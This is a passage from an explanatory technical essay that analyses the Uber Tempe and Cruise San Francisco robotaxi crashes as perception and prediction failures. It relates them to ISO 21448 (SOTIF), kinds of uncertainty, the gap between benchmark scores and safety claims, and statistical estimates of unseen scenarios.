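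The main technical analysis of the San Francisco crash is by Exponent, an engineering consultancy hired by Cruise, the car's operator. The published version is heavily redacted, and Stanford CIS (2024), an internet law centre at Stanford, complained that it conceals even the number of cameras on the car. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the events from the readable parts, and he advises readers to assume that those parts present Cruise as favourably as possible.

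### Tempe: how a label determined the predicted path

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental driving software was travelling at about 45 mph in the right lane of a Tempe road. A woman pushing a bicycle was crossing from the median at a place without a crosswalk. The SUV hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

The software had first detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". As NTSB explains in its *Vehicle Automation Report*, the label also determined the object's "goal", meaning where the software expected it to go:

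- A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane got the goal of travelling along that lane.
- An "other" object got no goal. The software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the SUV's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk got no goal either, but if the label stayed the same, the software could predict a path from the person's observed velocity.

The software predicted the object's path from the goal and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded those positions and started again. The table shows the result.

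| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
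| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

None of the recorded predictions describes someone walking across the road. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around a stationary object. It registered an emergency only at 1.2 seconds, because the "bicycle" was now in the SUV's lane.

Her positions alone would have given a much earlier warning. According to NTSB, she was about 10 feet from the median 5.6 seconds before impact and had just entered the left through lane at 3.9 seconds. Based on the lane widths, the edge of that lane was roughly 20 feet from the median, so she had covered about 10 feet in 1.7 seconds, or 6 feet per second. At that pace she would cover another 23 feet before the SUV arrived, which would take her across the 13.6-foot left lane and about 9 feet into the SUV's lane, slightly right of its centre. The damage to the SUV was also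 slightly right of centre.

This is a rough calculation made with hindsight, and live measurements are noisier. But it needs only two positions and the time between them, and it works whether the software classifies the moving object as a pedestrian, a bicycle or unknown.

### San Francisco: a person the car stopped tracking

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan pulled away from a green light in adjacent lanes. About two seconds later, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against the signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car.

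The times below come from Koopman's reconstruction and count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The software loses continuous track of her |
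| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software sends braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again, with the woman underneath |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

According to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the label "side impact" led the car to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

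The software based its diagnosis on where it had tracked her just before the impact. By then, the car's own body was largely hiding her from the lidar, the laser sensor that measures distances. Carrier Management (2024), an insurance trade publication, reported from Exponent's analysis that most of her body except her legs was out of the lidar's view. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but, according to Koopman, did not classify or track them.

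A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software failed to recognise this and tried to pull over further.

The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if her body had not obstructed a wheel. The wheel spun, and the software entered a degraded mode that stopped the car. Luu, in notes on the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report for Cruise, writes that the software had diagnosed a failed wheel-speed sensor, which would mean the car stopped because of a second wrong diagnosis.

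### Missing class, missing relation or wrong estimate

Some errors in the two crashes occurred because the software lacked a needed category, and others because it chose the wrong one from those it had.

| Crash | Error | Kind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The software never chose "pedestrian", although the label was available | wrong estimate | NTSB |
| Tempe | Pedestrians had no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk | missing relation | NTSB |
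| Tempe | The software discarded earlier positions when the label changed | wrong estimate of movement | NTSB |
| Tempe | The labels did not include a person pushing a bicycle | missing class | the labels are documented, but their role in the crash is interpretation |
| San Francisco | The software did not consider that the Nissan might hit the woman | missing relation | Exponent, as Koopman reports it |
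| San Francisco | The software classified a frontal impact as a side impact | wrong estimate | Exponent |
| San Francisco | The software did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane | wrong estimate | Exponent |
| San Francisco | The software had no way to represent a person under the car | missing relation | interpretation |

The missing goal in Tempe is the clearest case of a missing relation. NTSB found that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The better-supported reading is that the design left out the expectation that someone might cross away from a crosswalk, but still allowed the software to predict such a path if it kept the right label. In the more detailed description of the design, the software could label a pedestrian away from a crosswalk and follow the person's movement. The report's later analysis also treats the wrong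 label and the missing goal as separate problems. One sentence in the report conflicts with this reading, because it suggests that the missing consideration for jaywalking is also why the software never labelled the woman a pedestrian.

Whether a new class would have helped is less clear. A person pushing a bicycle has features of both a pedestrian and a cyclist, which may explain some of the changing labels, but the NTSB doesn't offer this explanation. A label such as "person with bicycle" would have needed the right goal, because if Uber had given it the same goal as a bicycle, the software would still have expected her to move along the lane.

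Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough either. The software labeled her a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. At 6 feet per second, she moved more than 6 feet sideways in that time, but the log shows no change from the left-lane prediction. The goal attached to the wrong label may have outweighed the movement the software had detected.

After the crash, Uber added the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version labelled the woman a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time. The simulation can't show which change produced this result, because Uber tested them together with other updates.

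In San Francisco, the evidence is strongest that the software failed to represent the relation between the woman and the Nissan. It was tracking both before the first collision, and their predicted paths were consistent with a crash, but Exponent found that the software did not account for that possibility. A list of relations between the Cruise car and each nearby object would also omit this relation, because it is between two other road users.

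The published findings don't establish whether Cruise's software could represent a person under the vehicle. Even if it could, it would have missed the relation because it was no longer tracking the woman. The same thing happens in a benchmark's detection mode when the detector misses an object.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update. *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that closed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation, quotes Cruise's description of the problem as a possible pullover after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground". According to Cruise, the updated car would have stayed where it was after the 2 October collision. This remedy didn't necessarily require a new relation, because a car can stay put after any unclear collision without representing a person underneath it.

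The crashes also differ in how the software handled unidentified objects. In Tempe, it treated an unknown object as stationary and usually ignored it. In San Francisco, it detected "occupied space" ahead and braked in case a vulnerable person was there. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, although the braking came too late to prevent the impact. A system can therefore respond cautiously to something outside its categories. After the impact, however, Cruise's software assigned the collision a definite category, "side impact", and acted on it.

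Neither NTSB's findings nor the causes in Cruise's summary of Exponent's work mention a research benchmark, so the crashes are not evidence that VG150 or any similar list made a car unsafe. They matter here because the same kind of gap could go unnoticed in a test. If Uber had tested path prediction only with pedestrians at crosswalks, for example, its software could have scored perfectly even though it lacked the goal that was missing in Tempe.

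Uber's staff knew that people crossed away from crosswalks, although the software's goals did not include this situation. The company's test vehicles had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and operators told NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing this way. Their training included motorised dummies that did the same.

The San Francisco sequence was much less common, and Cruise staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through it "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". Koopman objects that developers' views of what is reasonable should not replace systematic safety engineering. He also points out that the software didn't need to predict the whole sequence, since a pedestrian who had stopped in traffic or a collision in the next lane could have been reason enough to slow down.

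### Causes beyond perception

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. She had been looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the SUV was moving, and her phone account was streaming a television show. An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond.

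The braking design removed another chance to reduce the harm. When the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second and gave the operator no alert. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could cause sudden, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not to make the impact less severe.

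It also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s³. Reaching full braking under those limits takes 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds, longer than the 1.2 seconds that remained.

Uber had also disabled the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a constant walking speed, so the real result could have been worse. But in a closed-course test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle testing organisation, the standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. Volvo's system, which only had to detect people and vehicles on a collision course, would therefore probably have done better than Uber's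 broader software.

NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. The company had no dedicated safety manager, rarely reviewed the videos of its operators, and had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier. According to NTSB, further contributing factors were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

In San Francisco, the Nissan's driver caused the first collision and fled. Cruise describes its car's impact with the woman as unavoidable. But according to Koopman, Exponent calculated that braking as soon as she entered the car's lane, 0.78 seconds before impact, would have avoided contact. Exponent didn't think a human driver could have reacted that quickly, so whether the impact was unavoidable depends on whether the standard is a person or a computer.

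The decision to move again is harder to defend. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. The Cruise car waited only 0.05 seconds. Remote staff connected to it within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and no safety driver was on board to intervene. Koopman suggests that pressure to keep stranded robotaxis from blocking traffic may have encouraged this design.

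Cruise's conduct after the crash made the failure harder for regulators to examine. The law firm Quinn Emanuel found, in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with officials the day after the crash. Cruise played or tried to play the full video at those meetings but didn't point out the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video properly. The firm said the evidence did not establish that Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. It relied mainly on company documents and interviews with Cruise employees and contractors, and didn't interview the regulators.

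NHTSA had opened its investigation to find out whether Cruise's cars were exercising appropriate caution around pedestrians. It reviewed 2,759 reports, of which Cruise had classed 1,113 as involving a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those were collisions, and three caused injuries. NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because the recall addressed the car's behaviour after a collision and Cruise had stopped operating. In the closing document, NHTSA relies on Cruise's statement that the updated car would have stayed still, and reports no test of whether the software could recognise a person underneath the car.

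## The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448: from a test score to a safety claim

A car can injure someone even when every part of it works as its designers intended. In Tempe, for example, Uber's software had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which was a design gap rather than a malfunction. ISO 21448 is the international standard for this kind of hazard. ISO (2022) calls its subject the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and defines it as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by a system's functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip.

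There are two kinds of functional insufficiency. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, for example when an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. An insufficiency of specification is something the developers left out or specified badly. ISO's example is an uncommon road sign that the specification doesn't include, so the system can't process it properly.

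A relation missing from a predicate list is a similar gap. ISO's definition of a scene includes the relationships among the things in it, so relations are within the standard's scope. But a missing relation counts as an insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or leave the system unable to handle foreseeable misuse.

### Known and unknown scenarios

The standard sorts scenarios by whether developers know of them and whether they make the system behave hazardously. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists the four resulting areas. The examples in the table are invented.

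| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 2: low sun hides a red light from the camera, and the developers know it | Area 1: the car follows another car in clear weather |
| Unknown | Area 3: nobody has thought of a person trapped under the car, and the car drives on | Area 4: nobody has thought of a carnival float, but the car keeps a safe distance from it |

For Area 2, developers assess the risk and change the system until the risk is acceptable. Area 3 is harder. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) explains that developers must show with sufficient confidence that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios meets the acceptance criteria. Their tests must also cover the possible scenarios representatively. Shrinking Area 3 isn't the same as reducing risk, because an area's size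 is the number of scenarios in it, and one frequent scenario with severe consequences can add more risk than many rare, mild ones.

An acceptance criterion sets the tolerable level of risk. It can take the form P(harm) ≤ 10⁻ˣ per hour, according to *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023). Developers then derive a validation target from it, such as an endurance run of a certain length without hazardous behaviour. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) reports that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk. The standard doesn't supply the number or probability of hazardous scenarios.

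Nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, so evidence about Area 3 has to come from sampling, such as long drives or randomly varied simulated scenes. Because these tests check for hazardous behaviour rather than wrong words, they can expose a relation that is on no list, provided it occurs during the test and affects what the car does. They will still miss some hazards, so developers must also plan before release how they will monitor the system in use.

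### Three kinds of uncertainty

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in modelling the world. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness that the model describes. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps or inaccuracies that the model's makers know about. Ontological uncertainty arises when the model leaves out something relevant altogether.

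They illustrate the three kinds of uncertainty with a universe of two planets. If a model gives only the probability of finding a planet in each region, the uncertainty about where the planet is at a given moment is aleatory. If those probabilities come from too few observations, the resulting error is epistemic uncertainty. If there is a third planet that the model leaves out, the uncertainty is ontological.

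Their perception example is a camera system that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. On the road, 60% of objects are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. The uncertainty from this mix is aleatory, because someone who knew the exact percentages still couldn't predict the next object. The developers' doubt about how well the system tells cars from pedestrians is epistemic, and the 10% of objects that are neither represent ontological uncertainty.

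In this example, the system outputs "none" for 4.5% of cars and pedestrians but for 70% of unknown objects. The share of "none" outputs that come from unknown objects is therefore

(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.045) = 0.07 / 0.1105 = 63%.

Gansch and Adee's probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9. If the missing 0.1 belongs to "none", the share is 66%. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a system can report an empty road when its vocabulary has no label for an object that is there.

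The child beside the van can involve all three:

| Uncertainty | Example | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory | whether the child will step into the road | nothing, within the chosen model |
| Epistemic | how often the system confuses "crouching beside" with "standing beside" | more tests of these two predicates |
| Ontological | the model has no "reaching under" | a study of real street scenes, then a new predicate |

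A missing predicate belongs in the last row, because more tests of "near" and "beside" would never reveal it. Gansch and Adee also describe ontological uncertainty as not knowing that one doesn't know, which fits less well when developers know about a relation and leave it out. Uber's staff, for instance, knew that people crossed away from crosswalks. The system's model is still incomplete in such a case, but for the developers the gap is a known insufficiency of specification.

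### Which facts a car must perceive

Developers can reduce accidental omissions by writing down what the system must perceive. Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, argue that safety requirements should specify the types of facts to perceive and how much uncertainty is acceptable in each driving situation. These facts can include relations. Developers derive these requirements from a hazard analysis. For example, a car must perceive a large pothole for safety but slight roughness only for comfort.

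Definitions also matter. Czarnecki and Salay define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. The woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe was a pedestrian by that definition.

A requirement for the van scene might be to detect a person partly under a vehicle at up to 30 metres, within half a second, and to miss at most one case in 1,000 (the numbers are invented). A developer can check whether any predicate on a benchmark's list matches this requirement. If none does, the benchmark score is no evidence that the system meets it.

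A list of required facts is still closed, but its makers choose the entries for their potential to cause harm and not for their frequency in photographs. It can also grow. Adee, Gansch and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving*, describe a procedure for finding conditions that make a lidar system perform badly:

1. Experts list conditions that could make the system miss objects, such as occlusion and reflection.
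2. A statistical model learns from recorded data how often the system misses objects under each combination of conditions.
3. The researchers search for test scenes with too many results that are improbable under this model. At a significance level of 5%, a scene with 20 objects should contain about one, so they select scenes with more.
4. Experts inspect those scenes, name possible new conditions and test whether adding them improves the model.

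One scene in the paper shows cars loaded on a trailer, a relation that a list of weather and visibility conditions would omit. The procedure still depends on a person to name the relation, and on recordings in which it occurs. Most of the paper's data came from European highways, where a child is unlikely to reach under a parked van.

### From a score to a claim

A benchmark score can support a safety claim only with further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, write this as

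M(F) ∧ A → I,

where M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the set of assumptions and I is the conclusion. They recommend four steps: define the conclusion, specify the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. They compare the argument to a bridge, which can fail if a single span does.

Suppose a developer reports high recall on a benchmark with 50 predicates and claims that "this system recognises safety-relevant relations". That claim rests on at least five groups of assumptions.

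| Subject | Assumption | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The predicates include every safety-relevant relation | A comparison with the hazard analysis, plus a search for relations that both omit |
| Images | The test images played no part in training and are a large, random sample of the scenes the claim covers | A search for duplicates, a record of how the images were chosen, and the number of cases per relation |
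| Labels | The labels are correct, and missing labels don't distort the score | Agreement between annotators, and negatives that people have checked |
| Metric | A high score means few dangerous misses and few false alarms | Both error rates for each predicate, at the confidence threshold the car uses, with an assessment of harm |
| Deployment | The system does as well with the car's own sensors and object detector, on the roads where it will drive | Tests on other datasets, road tests in each area, and monitoring after release |

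A benchmark with separate training and test images provides some of the evidence in the second row, but very little of the rest. The argument for the claim about safety-relevant relations often fails at the first row. For example, if "reaching under" is safety-relevant but isn't on the list, better images and labels for the other predicates won't help.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their method to ImageNet, an image classification benchmark. When researchers built a new test set in the same way as the original, models did 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores are therefore better evidence of which model is best than of how often a model will be wrong.

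That is enough for tracking research progress, but rankings can't support a safety claim, because the best of ten systems may still miss too many children. A safety claim needs an error rate that holds on the road, and relation models' results on new datasets give little reason to assume that a benchmark's error rate will hold there.

The fourth step is to narrow the claim. A high VG150 score might support the claim that the system finds most of the relations annotators would describe with these 50 predicates in photographs like those in Visual Genome. A developer making a claim about a car could limit it to ten relations in one city in daylight, and state a maximum miss rate for each relation.

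Deciding whether to put the car on the road takes more than a well-supported claim of that kind. For decisions, Freiesleben and Zezulka also require that the rule for using the score reflect costs and benefits, be fair to different groups and have no undesirable wider effects. For example, the miss rate could be low on average but much higher for people in wheelchairs.

### What zero failures can show

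All the numbers in this calculation and the next are invented. Suppose a system goes through 1,500 independent street scenes without missing a safety-relevant relation. If p is its true chance of a miss per scene, the chance of no misses in n scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ᵖⁿ when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

e⁻ᵖⁿ = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

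With n at 1,500, the bound is 0.2%. A car that passes through 100 such scenes a day could still miss a relation every five days.

The exponential formula follows from the Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) uses it in line with an annex to ISO 21448. The model assumes that events happen independently, at a constant average rate and never at the same moment. Successive frames from one drive are not independent tests, because they show nearly the same scene.

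The same model can set the length of a road test. In the annex's example, an emergency braking system must not brake unnecessarily more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. The average distance between those collisions is

B = M / A,

where M is the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. If vehicles drive 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. To show with 95% confidence that unnecessary braking is no more frequent, the car would have to drive about three times as far, or 6 million kilometres, without a single case. Betschinske and colleagues note that this approach leads to infeasible distances for more highly automated cars. They also reviewed ways to shorten the tests and found none that could fully replace driving on real roads.

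The bound applies only to the mix of scenes that the test sampled. Suppose a person reaches under a vehicle in one scene out of 10,000. A random sample of 1,500 scenes has an 86% chance (e⁻⁰·¹⁵) of including no such case. The system could miss every such person and still be well within the 0.2% bound, since these misses would affect only 0.01% of scenes. If the developer had selected only scenes with relations from a fixed list, the bound wouldn't apply to other relations.

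### How often a new kind of relation will appear

The Good–Turing estimate concerns the kinds that a sample has missed. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to Good and Turing's wartime attempts to break the Enigma cipher. It puts the chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind at about

U₁ / n,

where U₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimator in the same way, as the share of the sample that consists of items seen only once.

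When one observation is removed from the sample, its kind is missing from the rest only if it was seen exactly once. U₁/n is therefore the share of observations that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others.

Suppose people watch street video and describe 1,000 relations in their own words, and a researcher then merges the synonyms:

| Kind of relation | Observations |
|---|---|
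| beside | 400 |
| ahead of | 330 |
| crossing in front of | 150 |
| following | 70 |
| holding | 20 |
| five kinds, seen twice each | 10 |
| twenty kinds, seen once each, including "reaching under" | 20 |

The estimate is 20/1,000, or 2%. If a car encounters ten relations a minute, it will at first meet a new kind about every five minutes. The 2% is the combined probability of all unseen kinds and doesn't show how likely any particular one is. "Reaching under" counts as seen, although one example is far too few to test a system on. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to kinds with fewer examples than a minimum set by the developer.

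A closed vocabulary makes the estimate useless. If the annotators had been limited to the five most common predicates, they would have forced the other 30 observations into those five or left them out. No kind would have appeared only once, so the estimate would have been zero. The estimate would also be zero for VG150, because its makers kept only the 50 most frequent predicates in Visual Genome. Counting "under" and "beneath" as different kinds, however, makes the street seem more varied than it is. The calculation therefore needs free descriptions and a good rule for synonyms.

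### Harm and a change of place

ISO defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but both calculations deal only with probability. They give a missed (dog, beside, bench) the same weight as a missed (child, reaching under, van). In one city, 2% of relations might be unseen but all harmless, while in another only 0.1% are unseen but some involve people lying in the road.

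Restricting the Good–Turing estimate to "interesting" items, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) does, fixes part of this problem. If four of the twenty kinds seen once were hazardous, the estimated chance of meeting a new hazardous kind would be 4/1,000, or 0.4%. But somebody has to decide which kinds are hazardous, and the formula still ignores severity, so a dented bumper counts as much as a death.

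Both methods also assume that future scenes come from the same distribution as the sample. A test on wide suburban roads reveals little about an old town with trams and market stalls, where the share of new relations could be far above 2%. Neither formula can detect such a change. Snow or a new traffic law can have the same effect, and a software update can change the failure rate itself. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues, developers may need to reconsider their risk evaluation when such assumptions change. To use either method in the old town, developers would have to collect a new sample there.

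### Acting safely without naming the relation

A car may not need a word for a relation in order to act safely. If it brakes for any solid object in its path, it can avoid a child who is reaching under a van without representing "reaching under". The Tempe crash lends this argument some support, because Volvo's simpler braking system would probably have done better than Uber's software. The argument also fits ISO 21448, under which a missing predicate matters only if it affects safety. A developer who takes this position doesn't need a relation benchmark, but does need evidence that the car detects obstacles of every kind and brakes in time.

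But unnecessary emergency braking is also hazardous under ISO 21448, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, because another vehicle may hit the car from behind or passengers may fall. A car that brakes hard for every plastic bag and puff of steam would soon fail the 6-million-kilometre test. To brake less often, it has to distinguish dangerous situations from harmless ones, and the danger sometimes depends on the relation between objects. For example, a mattress on the roof of a car ahead is harmless if the driver has tied it down.

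Braking for obstacles also comes too late when the danger isn't yet in the car's path. A car travelling at 50 km/h that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If the child runs out from behind the van 10 metres ahead, the car will hit the child at about 44 km/h. At 20 km/h, it would have stopped in 5 metres. To be going that slowly, the car must either recognise beforehand that the child might follow the ball or slow down beside every parked van. The second policy needs no predicate for the child's action, but it would make the car very slow on many city streets.

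In other situations there is no obstacle ahead to brake for, as when the Cruise car in San Francisco moved again with the woman underneath it. A general rule to remain stopped after any unclear impact would have protected her, but someone had to think of it before the crash, and it only works if the car detects the impact.
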